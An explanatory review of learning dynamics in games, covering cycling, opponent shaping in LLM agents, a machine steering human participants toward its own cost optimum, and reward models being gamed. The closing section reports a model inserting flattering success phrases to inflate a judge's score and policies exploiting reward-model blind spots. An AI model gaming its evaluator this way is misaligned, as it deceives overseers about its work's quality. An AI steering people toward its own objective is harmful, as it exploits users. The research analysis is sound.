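In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the averages fail to converge. The game has two players, three actions each and a single Nash equilibrium, but fictitious play moves away from that equilibrium and eventually repeats a cycle of six action pairs. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that the time spent on each pair grows geometrically from one cycle to the next. In matching pennies, the runs grow by a fixed amount, so each run makes up a shrinking share of the history of play. But if each cycle takes twice as long as the last, for example, the latest cycle always makes up about half of that history, so the average keeps moving.

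Biggar and Papadimitriou also work out which cycles are stable. Each player keeps a running total of what each of its actions would have earned. While no player switches actions, these totals grow at constant rates, so one lap of the cycle multiplies them by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if the matrix stretches one direction by a factor above 1 and by more than any other direction, and if play that starts in that direction follows the cycle. In matching pennies, one lap returns the totals to their starting values, so a small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring cycle, where it stays.

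A computer can check a given cycle in polynomial time, although finding one may be hard. The test gives the same answer for the *replicator dynamic*, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. This suggests such cycles depend more on the game than on the details of the learning rule.

Cycling can benefit the players. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues on a three-player game in which players can earn far more while cycling than they would at the equilibrium.

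Learning can also be chaotic, as Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 for zero-sum rock-paper-scissors (quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited*, 2007). The players' path can be simple or complex, depending on where they start. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) reports chaos in so many dimensions that behaviour is essentially random for most purposes. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two players and two actions each. A classical theorem rules out chaos when only two numbers change continuously, so chaos in games this small must come from discrete steps or from something else the players keep track of. It is less clear whether people would stay in such a pattern, because they might change how they learn.

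### Limits on any learning rule

There are limits to what a better learning rule can do. A rule is *uncoupled* if a player's updates depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Separate learners naturally use such rules because they rarely know what the others want. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell studied a broad class of uncoupled rules, those that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time and respond only to current play. They proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

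Suppose we change matching pennies so that the opponent earns 3 points when it shows tails and the matcher shows heads, and leave every other payoff the same. At the new equilibrium, the matcher must show heads one time in three, because that is the only frequency at which the opponent earns the same on average from heads and tails. The matcher's own payoffs have not changed, so they give it no reason to move from one half to one third.

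Memory can help learners converge, but it has limits. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) let each learner keep extra internal state, such as a forecast of its payoffs. They prove that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium at which every player plays every action with positive probability, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. They also prove that for some pairs of games, no single rule of this kind works on both. Someone therefore has to choose the rule with the game in mind, which loses much of the appeal of uncoupled learning.

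Computation is a separate obstacle to convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe a convergent process that picks a Nash equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but computing even one step of this process is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that every process that always converges has steps that are hard to compute, unless all problems in PPAD are easy.

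They have not proved this, and they give reasons why the usual methods of proof may fail. They do prove that if a process had easily computed steps and an easily computed Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls until the players reach an equilibrium, then two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different would be the same. So in general games, there is probably no tractable substitute for the single learner's falling loss.

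Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, find an obstacle to stable learning that remains even with unlimited computing power. They consider first-order Nash equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium where no player's payoff slopes upward in any direction that player can move. In their example, two players each choose three numbers between 0 and 1 in a zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff, and the equilibria form a closed loop plus one separate point. No continuous deterministic rule can leave every equilibrium fixed and draw all starting points steadily towards the set of equilibria. Similarly, we can't shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it if every point on the rim must stay put.

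This result rules out such a guarantee for gradient steps, momentum and several of the corrections below. It doesn't apply to methods that use randomness or target one chosen equilibrium. Most neural network training uses random samples of data, so it's uncertain how widely the result applies in practice.

### Games that do settle

Some games, called *potential games*, have a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. The simplest examples are games in which all players receive the same reward. If players improve one at a time, each improvement raises the function, so they can't cycle, and with finitely many choices they must eventually stop. They can still cycle if they move simultaneously. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road may keep swerving to the same side of it if each responds only to the other's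 last move.

As with retraining, the players can settle on a bad outcome. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter earns 1 and the other earns 3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calculates what happens if the hunters revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the pair spends almost all its time hunting hare, the worse of the two equilibria, because a hare hunter still earns 3 if the partner makes a mistake. More training wouldn't change this outcome.

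In a second class of games, each player's own payoff curves enough to overcome the rotation. Suppose that in the xy game each player also pays a cost of a/2 times the square of its own number. The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at each step by a factor of:

(1 − ηa)² + η²

At η = 0.1, this is below 1 when a exceeds about 0.05, so a little curvature turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Games with this property everywhere are *strongly monotone*. They have at most one equilibrium, and the distance to it is a Lyapunov function for small enough steps. The joint convergence condition in multiplayer performative prediction similarly requires each predictor's own curvature to outweigh the predictors' influence on the data.

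In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study what happens when random noise never dies away. In the plain xy game, the noise stops the learners from circling steadily. Their average squared distance from the equilibrium keeps growing, and the expected time for them to get closer than they started is infinite. In a strongly monotone game, the learners keep wandering away but always come back. With a constant step size, they spend at least 75% of the time within a distance 2r₀ of the equilibrium in the long run, provided the equilibrium is in the interior and the region around it fits inside the allowed choices. The radius r₀ is larger for noisier feedback and larger steps.

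Zero-sum games in general fall between these cases, because average play settles but current play may keep moving. In all other games, no-regret learning guarantees only that average joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This guarantee can be weak: in one such pattern for rock-paper-scissors, a player could gain a third of a point per round by switching actions based on the one it was about to play.

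### Ways to damp the rotation

One remedy is to look ahead. In the *extragradient* method, both players take a trial step, measure their slopes at the trial point, and apply those slopes from the original point. In the xy game this gives:

new x = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 at η = 0.1. After 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times closer to the equilibrium, whereas plain gradient steps would have taken them about 145 times further away. The slopes at the trial point reflect the other player's next move, adding a small inward pull. *Optimistic* updates get nearly the same effect with less computation by using the previous slope to predict the next one.

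Zhang and Stella note in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) that the guarantees for optimistic methods typically assume accurate slopes, and that the methods perform worse with noise. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even though the average iterate converges quickly.

Developers can also let the players learn at different speeds. If one player is much faster, it stays close to its best response, so the slower player has roughly a single fixed loss to minimise. Suppose the first player minimises xy − x²/2 − y²/4 over x and the second maximises it over y. With equal small steps, they spiral away from zero. If the second player's steps are more than twice as large as the first's, they converge to zero. When the second player is much faster, it keeps y near 2x, so the first player's loss is close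 to x²/2.

But this changes what the players converge to. Zero isn't a Nash equilibrium here, because if y stayed at 0, the first player would gain by moving x in either direction. The first player stays at zero only because the second would respond so quickly. Unequal speeds don't help in the plain xy game, because the fast player has no best response to stay close to. Whenever x is positive, the fast player always does better with a larger y.

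*Regularisation* adds a penalty that pulls each player towards a reference strategy. The penalty supplies the missing curvature, but it also moves the point where the players settle, as in retraining. In the xy game, if the penalty is a/2 times the squared distance from the reference and a = 0.1, the players settle about a tenth as far from the equilibrium as the reference is. The developer can then move the reference to that point and repeat, which leaves about a hundredth of the original distance. A stronger penalty damps the rotation faster but makes less progress per stage. At a = 1, about 71% of the distance remains after each stage.

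The developer therefore has to tune the penalty and the timing of the resets. Zhang and Stella argue that this tuning becomes hard, and possibly unsafe, when the payoffs change. In their simulation of rock-paper-scissors with drifting payoffs, a regularised rule swung widely around the equilibrium. They prefer an older rule without a penalty, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which shifts probability towards any action that does better than the current average. In zero-sum games, this rule has a Lyapunov function of its own, and when noise is added it settles to within an error proportional to that noise. However, Biggar and colleagues note that it can cycle in other games.

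The fourth remedy is for learners to play their average strategy. In Cai and colleagues' version, each learner runs an ordinary algorithm privately but plays the average of all the strategies the algorithm has proposed so far. The algorithm still needs the payoffs that would have resulted if everyone had played their latest proposals, and the learner can calculate these from the payoffs it observes. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the opponent's algorithm proposes heads in round 1 and tails in round 2. In round 2 the opponent plays the average, a 50% chance of heads, and the matcher sees that heads has an expected payoff of 0. Doubling this and subtracting the 1 point that heads earned in round 1 gives −1, the payoff for heads against tails.

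Current play then exactly matches the average play of the original algorithm. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the original algorithm, the error in zero-sum games shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The players don't need to communicate, but they must all use the method, and each must see what every action would have earned. Payoffs must also be linear in each player's strategy and in the others' joint strategy. If players see only the payoff of the action they took, the proven rate falls to roughly T to the power −1/5, so halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds. Zhang and Stella object that time averages carry outdated information when payoffs change, and this probably applies here too.

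### From small games to neural networks

Gradient steps behave almost linearly near an equilibrium of any game with smooth losses, so two large neural networks can spiral for the same reason as x and y. The historical example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The xy game is at the core of its objective.

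The guarantees carry over much less well to neural networks. A policy's expected payoff in a small game is linear in its action probabilities, but not in the weights of the network that produces them. Averaging two networks' weights therefore doesn't average their policies, and the subtraction step of Cai and colleagues no longer works on weights. Lotidis and colleagues point out that large models usually train with learning rates that stay effectively constant, so such models would keep moving near an equilibrium even in a well-behaved game.

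Developers have used the remedies anyway. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes how neural fictitious self-play trains a second network to imitate the agent's past play, so that this network serves as the average. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, uses regularisation with a slowly changing reference policy. According to Cai and colleagues, some researchers now also model the training of language models on human preferences as a two-player zero-sum game.

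The impossibility results show that a given class of learning rules fails to reach equilibrium in some games, but a particular pair of networks may never play one of those games. To test whether a policy is near equilibrium, a developer can freeze it and train a new opponent against it. If the opponent wins easily, the policy is far from equilibrium, even if its training curve was flat. If the opponent fails to win, the result is harder to interpret, because the opponent may have trained badly.

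## Can one learner steer what another learns?

The remedies for circling in games mostly change how a learner reacts to its opponent. But the opponent's next update often depends on what the learner does now, so the learner can also choose actions to influence that update. This is called *opponent shaping*, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning dynamics. The "opponent" can be any other participant, including a partner.

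### Adding the other learner's update

The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Suppose two agents have one parameter each, x and y, and each wants a high expected return, V₁ for the first and V₂ for the second. A *naive learner* moves its own parameter in the direction that raises its return, as if the other parameter would stay still. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it would get after the other agent's next update, Δy. For a small update, that return is:

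V₁(x, y + Δy) ≈ V₁(x, y) + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y

If the other agent is a naive learner with step size η, then Δy = η · ∂V₂/∂y. This slope usually depends on x, so the first agent can influence the update. Differentiating with respect to x, while holding ∂V₁/∂y fixed as Foerster and colleagues do, gives the LOLA step:

change in x = δ · ∂V₁/∂x + δη · ∂V₁/∂y · ∂²V₂/∂x∂y

The first term is an ordinary gradient step of size δ. In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂y is how much the first agent gains when y rises, and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is how much the gradient that the second agent follows changes when x rises. The extra term therefore pushes x in the direction that makes the second agent learn something useful to the first.

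In the xy game, where one player wants the product to be small and the other wants it to be large, the extra term is −δηx for the first player and −δηy for the second. Both terms pull the players towards the equilibrium at zero. When δ = η and both players use LOLA, their full updates are exactly the extragradient updates, so they spiral inwards. If only one player uses LOLA, still with δ = η, the pair stays on a fixed ellipse. Foerster and colleagues found a similar effect in repeated matching pennies, where pairs of LOLA agents settled near the 50/50 equilibrium and pairs of naive learners did not.

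### Why reciprocity appears

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. When the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected returns are:

V₁ = 2q − p − 2

V₂ = 2p − q − 2

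V₂ contains no product of p and q, so ∂²V₂/∂p∂q is zero and the extra term vanishes. If the game is played only once, one player's cooperation doesn't change the other's incentive to defect, so it can't shape what the other learns.

Repetition changes this because a player can make its cooperation conditional. As a simplified case, let the first player cooperate with probability a + r if the other cooperated in the previous round, and with probability a otherwise. Let the second cooperate with probability q in every round. The first player's long-run rate of cooperation is then a + rq, and the average returns are:

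V₁ = (2 − r)q − a − 2

V₂ = (2r − 1)q + 2a − 2

The second player's slope in q is 2r − 1, so a naive learner moves towards cooperation once r exceeds ½. Ordinary gradient steps would not raise the first player's r that far, because ∂V₁/∂r = −q, so reciprocating lowers its immediate payoff. LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to that slope, so r rises whenever 2η(2 − r) exceeds q. It adds nothing to the slope for a, because unconditional cooperation doesn't change the other player's incentive, so a falls to zero. The combination a = 0 and r = 1 is *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move.

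For this to last, the step size η must exceed ⅓. Otherwise, r does not stay above ½ once the second player cooperates in every round.

In the experiments, each agent had five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents ended with −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled play, the LOLA average fell to −1.17.

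A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner got −1.28, and the naive learner got −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, so shaping didn't just transfer reward from one agent to the other. An agent also gained by switching to LOLA, whichever method its partner used. When an agent looked one level further ahead by assuming that its partner also used LOLA, both agents' returns fell.

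Foerster and colleagues also trained neural networks on the Coin Game, in which an agent gains one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour. Real competitors would probably have to do the same, since they rarely publish their weights.

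LOLA also assumes the other agent is a naive learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA's extra term can also be nonzero at a stable fixed point, so LOLA can push agents away from it. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several corrections, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead method.

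### Treating the other's learning as the environment

A shaper doesn't need a formula for the other agent's update if it can observe the effects. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats the whole learning process as a *meta-game*, in which each step is a complete episode of the original game and the shaper's action is its choice of policy for the next episode. Between episodes, the other agent learns in its usual way. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the shaper to maximise its reward over many episodes, whereas LOLA looks only one update ahead. The shaper can therefore accept a loss now if that teaches the opponent behaviour that benefits the shaper later.

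What the shaper learns depends on its training partner. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), shapers trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, while two shapers trained against each other learn to reciprocate.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi applied this approach to language models. Both agents started from gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. Each trial had five episodes, and each episode was 20 rounds of one game. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode. The shaper updated only after a whole trial, so its reward included the effects of its early moves on the opponent's later policies. The shaper's prompt contained the latest pair of moves and a tally of earlier outcomes, but nothing about the opponent's weights.

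The table gives the average reward per round after training. In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither swerves. In the last row, the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
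| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These effects are large, and the shaper earned similar rewards in the first three games whether its opponents started out more or less cooperative. An agent that had a tally of past outcomes but trained in the ordinary way did not shape its opponent effectively. In the stag hunt, nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, the worse equilibrium, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag.

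However, the exploited opponents learned badly. An agent that always defects in this prisoner's dilemma gets at least 1 per round, yet the shaper's opponent ended with 0.10. In matching pennies, an agent that plays at random gets zero on average, yet the opponent lost almost every round. A no-regret learner could not stay so far below these levels for long, so a learner can have some protection against exploitation without knowing anything about the shaper.

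In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Training may have gone wrong because the opponent had almost stopped trying defection by that last stage, and so had little evidence that defecting earned a higher reward.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model, on games where each player chose between two moves by outputting a single token. Agents that can talk might negotiate or make threats, which could make shaping easier or harder. The opponent also changed its weights after every episode. This kind of shaping can't work on an agent whose weights stay fixed during deployment, though an agent that learns by keeping notes might still be vulnerable.

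### Leaders and followers

Game theory has an older way to describe one-sided influence. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader chooses an action knowing that a follower will respond with its own best action. At a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player takes the other's action as given. In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a policy that sets its action for each action the follower might take, and the follower then chooses its best action under that policy. For example, a shop is a Stackelberg leader if it sets a single price, and a reverse Stackelberg leader if it posts bulk discounts, because the price then depends on how much the customer buys.

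The same distinction applies in performative prediction. A developer who deploys the performatively optimal model acts as a Stackelberg leader, with the population as the follower, while a developer who only retrains acts like a player at a Nash equilibrium.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested these ideas on people. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The cursor's position was their action, h. A machine chose a second number, m, which participants couldn't see, and the height of the bar depended on both. Each side had its own cost to minimise:

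person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

For any h, the machine's best response is m = h. For any fixed m, the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. But if the machine always matches the person, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. That is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. Putting each predicted outcome into the cost formulas gives:

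| Predicted outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three ways for the machine to learn

The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. They kept the screen and instructions the same and changed only the machine's learning method.

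In the first experiment, the machine took gradient steps on its own cost during each 40-second trial, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed it didn't move, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest it matched h at every update, 60 times a second, and people settled near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. In theory, moving from the Nash equilibrium to this one cuts the person's cost by almost half and leaves the machine's unchanged.

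Two gradient learners would not behave like this, because they can settle only where each one's slope is zero with the other held fixed, and changing their speeds doesn't move that point. But the people were watching a bar that, when the machine responded almost instantly, already included its response. By keeping whatever shortened the bar, they learned the combined effect of their own actions and the machine's response, and so led the machine without seeing its actions.

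In the second experiment, the machine used a policy of the form m = Lh plus a constant, and estimated how people responded to it. It ran trials in pairs that differed only in the constant, then divided the change in h by the change in m. It treated this ratio as the person's rule for responding, calculated its own best policy, and repeated the process for ten rounds. At the start L is 1, and the person's h should in theory fall by 0.2 for each unit that m rises. The machine's best reply is to raise L to about 1.17, which changes the person's response. The process converges at L ≈ 1.35, where each side's expectation about the other is correct. Economists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*.

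By the last round, the slopes of both policies were statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. The actions had moved toward the predicted point but still differed significantly from it. The change left people better off and the machine worse off, even though the machine's model of them was fairly accurate. In each round, the machine wrongly treated the person's current way of responding as fixed, but its new policy then changed that response.

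In the third experiment, the machine adjusted L without modelling the person. It ran pairs of trials with slightly different values of L, compared its own cost in the two, and changed L in the direction that lowered that cost. This moved play towards the machine's global optimum at h = m = 0, where L is 5/11.

That slope works because it leaves a person at h = 0 with no reason to move. Moving slightly right makes the person worse off by 2/15 per unit directly. It also makes the machine move right by 5/11 as much, which makes the person better off by 22/75 per unit of m. That gain is 5/11 × 22/75 = 2/15 per unit of h, so the two effects cancel. People were still choosing their best action, but the machine's response determined which action was best.

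Chasnov and colleagues describe this outcome as being at the human's expense, which is true compared with the human-led equilibrium. But the human's cost of 0.096 is still well below the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, so people in this game did better when the machine steered them than when it never moved.

### How strong is this evidence?

The final machine costs in the third experiment did not differ significantly from the optimum, but this is weak evidence that they were equal to it. People's final actions were still about 0.7 standard deviations from the predicted point. The supplement gives t = 2.1 and P = 0.07 for that comparison, which fits a test on about 9 people. With 20 people, the same t would give a P of about 0.05, so either the test used fewer people than the others or the table contains an error.

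Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a different starting policy and with nine different targets for the machine, and repeated all three experiments with cost functions of a different mathematical form. Play moved in the predicted direction each time, so the general pattern doesn't rest on a single test. They published a version of the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

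*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) followed up the first experiment at the same university, with 30 people per version and two-dimensional actions in some versions. Faster machine adaptation again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led one. The two studies share researchers, so this is not an independent replication. The follow-up also did not repeat the third experiment, the one most relevant to steering.

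The follow-up also compared a display of only the current cost with one that added a grid of shaded dots showing the costs at nearby cursor positions. The grid moved people towards the Nash equilibrium, where a leader never does better than at its Stackelberg equilibrium and usually does worse. This is probably because the grid showed nearby costs as if the machine's action would stay the same, so people who followed it were ignoring how the machine would react.

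Studies by other groups are consistent with some of these findings. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* that pairs of people mostly reached Nash solutions in physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions instead. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people each shared a tracking task with a machine that estimated how much they cared about accuracy. The estimates levelled off within about 15 seconds when people were active, and the person and machine reached what the paper calls "apparent Nash equilibria". Neither study tested whether a machine could steer people to the outcome best for its own objective.

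The task in the steering experiments was also very artificial. The researchers assigned people a cost function, so nobody had personal aims at stake, and a flat payment of $2 gave them little reason to look for a better strategy. The machine could repeat the same short trial under controlled conditions, which made the effect of a small change in its policy easy to measure. A person who knew about the machine might resist its steering to get a better outcome. But the machine needed only its own cost as feedback and ten rounds of adjustment, so a system with far more interactions might be able to steer people even with much noisier feedback.

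Chasnov and colleagues suggest the same method could also help people who use exoskeletons and other assistive devices. A designer can set the machine's objective to reflect how much energy the wearer uses. The machine would then steer the wearer towards movements that take less effort.

### When user and decoder share a goal

A *brain-computer interface* turns signals from the brain into commands for a device such as a cursor or a prosthetic arm. Body-machine interfaces do the same with signals such as muscle activity or movement. In both, a *decoder* maps the user's biological signals to commands (Madduri, 2024, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*). The decoder can learn to interpret the user while the user learns to produce signals that the decoder interprets well.

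The two want the same result, but they can still get in each other's way. Suppose the cursor misses its target by an error e, and before the next attempt the user corrects a share a of it and the decoder a share b:

new e = (1 − a − b)e

A user with a = 1 would remove the error in one attempt if the decoder stayed fixed, and a decoder with b = 1 would do the same if the user stayed fixed. If both make the full correction at the same time, they overshoot, so an error of 1 becomes −1, then 1 again, and never shrinks. The error does shrink if one of them adapts more slowly.

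Merel and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that under the assumptions of their model, co-adaptation, in which the user and the decoder both learn, cannot eventually do better than a fully trained user with the best fixed decoder. If co-adaptation ends with a particular decoder, engineers could have installed that decoder on the first day and left it unchanged. A user who can learn the best strategy for any fixed decoder would then do at least as well, and the best fixed decoder is at least as good as this one.

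This result concerns final performance, so it leaves out much of what makes adaptation useful. Nobody knows the best decoder for a particular brain in advance, and a user who can barely move the cursor at first may never find a good strategy. The signals also change as electrodes shift or lose contact with neurons, so the best decoder may become a poor one within a few months.

Studies of adaptive training do report gains. *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control* (Orsborn et al., 2014) describes monkeys that learned to control a cursor while researchers adjusted their decoders, both to improve early performance and to compensate for changes in the recorded neurons. The monkeys improved and retained their skill. *The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis et al., 2018) reports signs of learning in both the decoder and its users, two people with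 spinal cord injuries who were trained for a competition. These results don't contradict the theorem, because adaptation helped with problems that the theorem assumes away. To contradict it, a study would have to show better performance with adaptation than a fully trained user achieves with the best fixed decoder, and that decoder would be very hard to identify.

Frequent recalibration can also hide how much of the improvement comes from the user. Let the user's signal be u times the intended movement, plus noise of size σ, and let the decoder multiply that signal by d. If d stays at 1 and the user raises u from 0.5 to 1, the cursor goes from covering half the intended distance to covering all of it, so the learning is obvious. If engineers instead recalibrate before every session by setting d = 1/u, the cursor covers the right distance throughout. The user's progress then appears only as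 a fall in the cursor's noise, from 2σ to σ, which engineers could easily credit to the recalibration. Recalibration may also slow learning, because it removes the distance error that would have prompted the user to raise u.

Retesting an early decoder can reveal the change, but the score can be misleading. The decoder from the first session has d = 2, so a user who has since reached u = 1 would move the cursor twice as far as intended. The score would be worse than on the first day even though the user's signal has doubled relative to the noise. To find out whether the user has learned, researchers should therefore measure the user's signal as well as the performance of the whole system.

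## What happens when parts of one AI system are trained on each other's outputs?

A user and a decoder that adapt to each other both work towards a target that neither can change. A language model in training may not have such a target. Its policy learns from the scores of a judge, which can be a reward model or a *verifier* (a model or program that judges whether an output is correct), and the judge may have learned from model outputs too. We call anything that keeps correcting the scores, and that training can't change, an *anchor*, such as tests that run a program or answers that a person has checked.

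### A policy and a fixed reward model

In the simplest setup, the developer freezes the reward model and then trains the policy on its scores. The reward model receives no feedback on whether its scores are right, so its errors remain, while the policy produces more and more of whatever the reward model overrates.

The judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose a share s of the policy's answers are good, and the judge approves good answers at rate g and bad ones at rate b. The average score is:

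sg + (1 − s)b

This rises by g − b for each unit increase in s, so improvement raises the score as long as the judge approves good answers more often than bad ones.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured these rates in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Command R7B, a language model from the company Cohere, on instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit or a banned word. One model turned each instruction into a checklist, and a fixed judge checked answers against each item. The smaller of their two main judges approved 87% of the requirements that an answer met and 28% of those it missed, a gap of 59 percentage points. When the same judge assessed whole answers at once, the gap was 14 points. Despite the judge's errors, 500 steps of training on checklist scores raised Command R7B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can mark exactly, from 73.9%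 to 84.2%.

But the formula treats all bad answers alike. A real judge overrates some far more than others, and training tends to steer the model toward those. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a model to predict what a computer would return after an agent's action, using a language model as the judge. The trained model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. Human raters can similarly reward flattery.

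Training a model on another model's scores can make it worse at its task. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to solve programming problems in up to four attempts, with test results after each attempt. One run used rewards from a fixed reward model, and others used rewards from running the code on tests. The reward-model run showed no clear improvement, and the share of its programs that worked collapsed after about 190 steps. The other runs stayed stable and kept improving. The researchers argue that no reward model can cover every program the model being trained might write, so its scores become unreliable as the code becomes less familiar.

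The result fits that explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. One of the stable runs also gave a detailed reward for every attempt, so detailed rewards alone didn't cause the collapse. But no run used the common penalty for moving far from the starting model. That penalty might have kept the policy near code that the reward model could judge. When the policy had only one attempt per problem, the reward-model run finished normally and scored on average about 0.9 points below the run with pass/fail rewards.

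Wang and colleagues also overstate the case when they call execution feedback inherently immune to such shifts, because tests check only some inputs, and about 11% of their training problems had ten tests or fewer. An exact reward can also favour the wrong program. Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. A program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones gets a pass rate of 82%, while one that passes 50 easy and 5 hard tests gets 50%, though the second may be closer to solving the difficult part. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the plain pass rate, the model solved 29.4% of a set of competition problems, compared with 31.6% under all-or-nothing rewards.

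### Training the judge as well

A developer can also update the judge during training. After the policy has trained against the current judge for a while, the developer collects the policy's new outputs, obtains labels for them and retrains the judge. The policy and the judge therefore co-adapt, and which errors can grow depends mostly on where the labels come from. Labels from people, tests or reference answers correct the judge on the outputs the policy now produces. But if the judge itself or a model with the same blind spots supplies the labels, the new training data will contain mistakes the judge already makes.

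Even with correct labels, the policy and the judge may not settle. Suppose an honest answer scores 1, and two worthless tricks, A and B, each score 2 until the judge has trained on labelled examples of them and 0 afterwards. The policy learns trick A. The developer retrains the judge on the latest outputs, and the policy moves to trick B. If the next retraining uses only the outputs with B, the judge may lose what it learned about A, and the policy can go back to it. The answers are then worthless in every round. If the developer keeps the old examples, both tricks score 0 after two rounds and the policy turns to honest answers. Performative prediction has a similar contrast between retraining on the latest data and retraining on all the data so far. However, a language model has far more than two tricks, so exhausting them could take many rounds.

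In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another learns to tell them apart from real ones. The real images give the second network a fixed reference, but training can still cycle, with each network adjusting to the other and neither settling.

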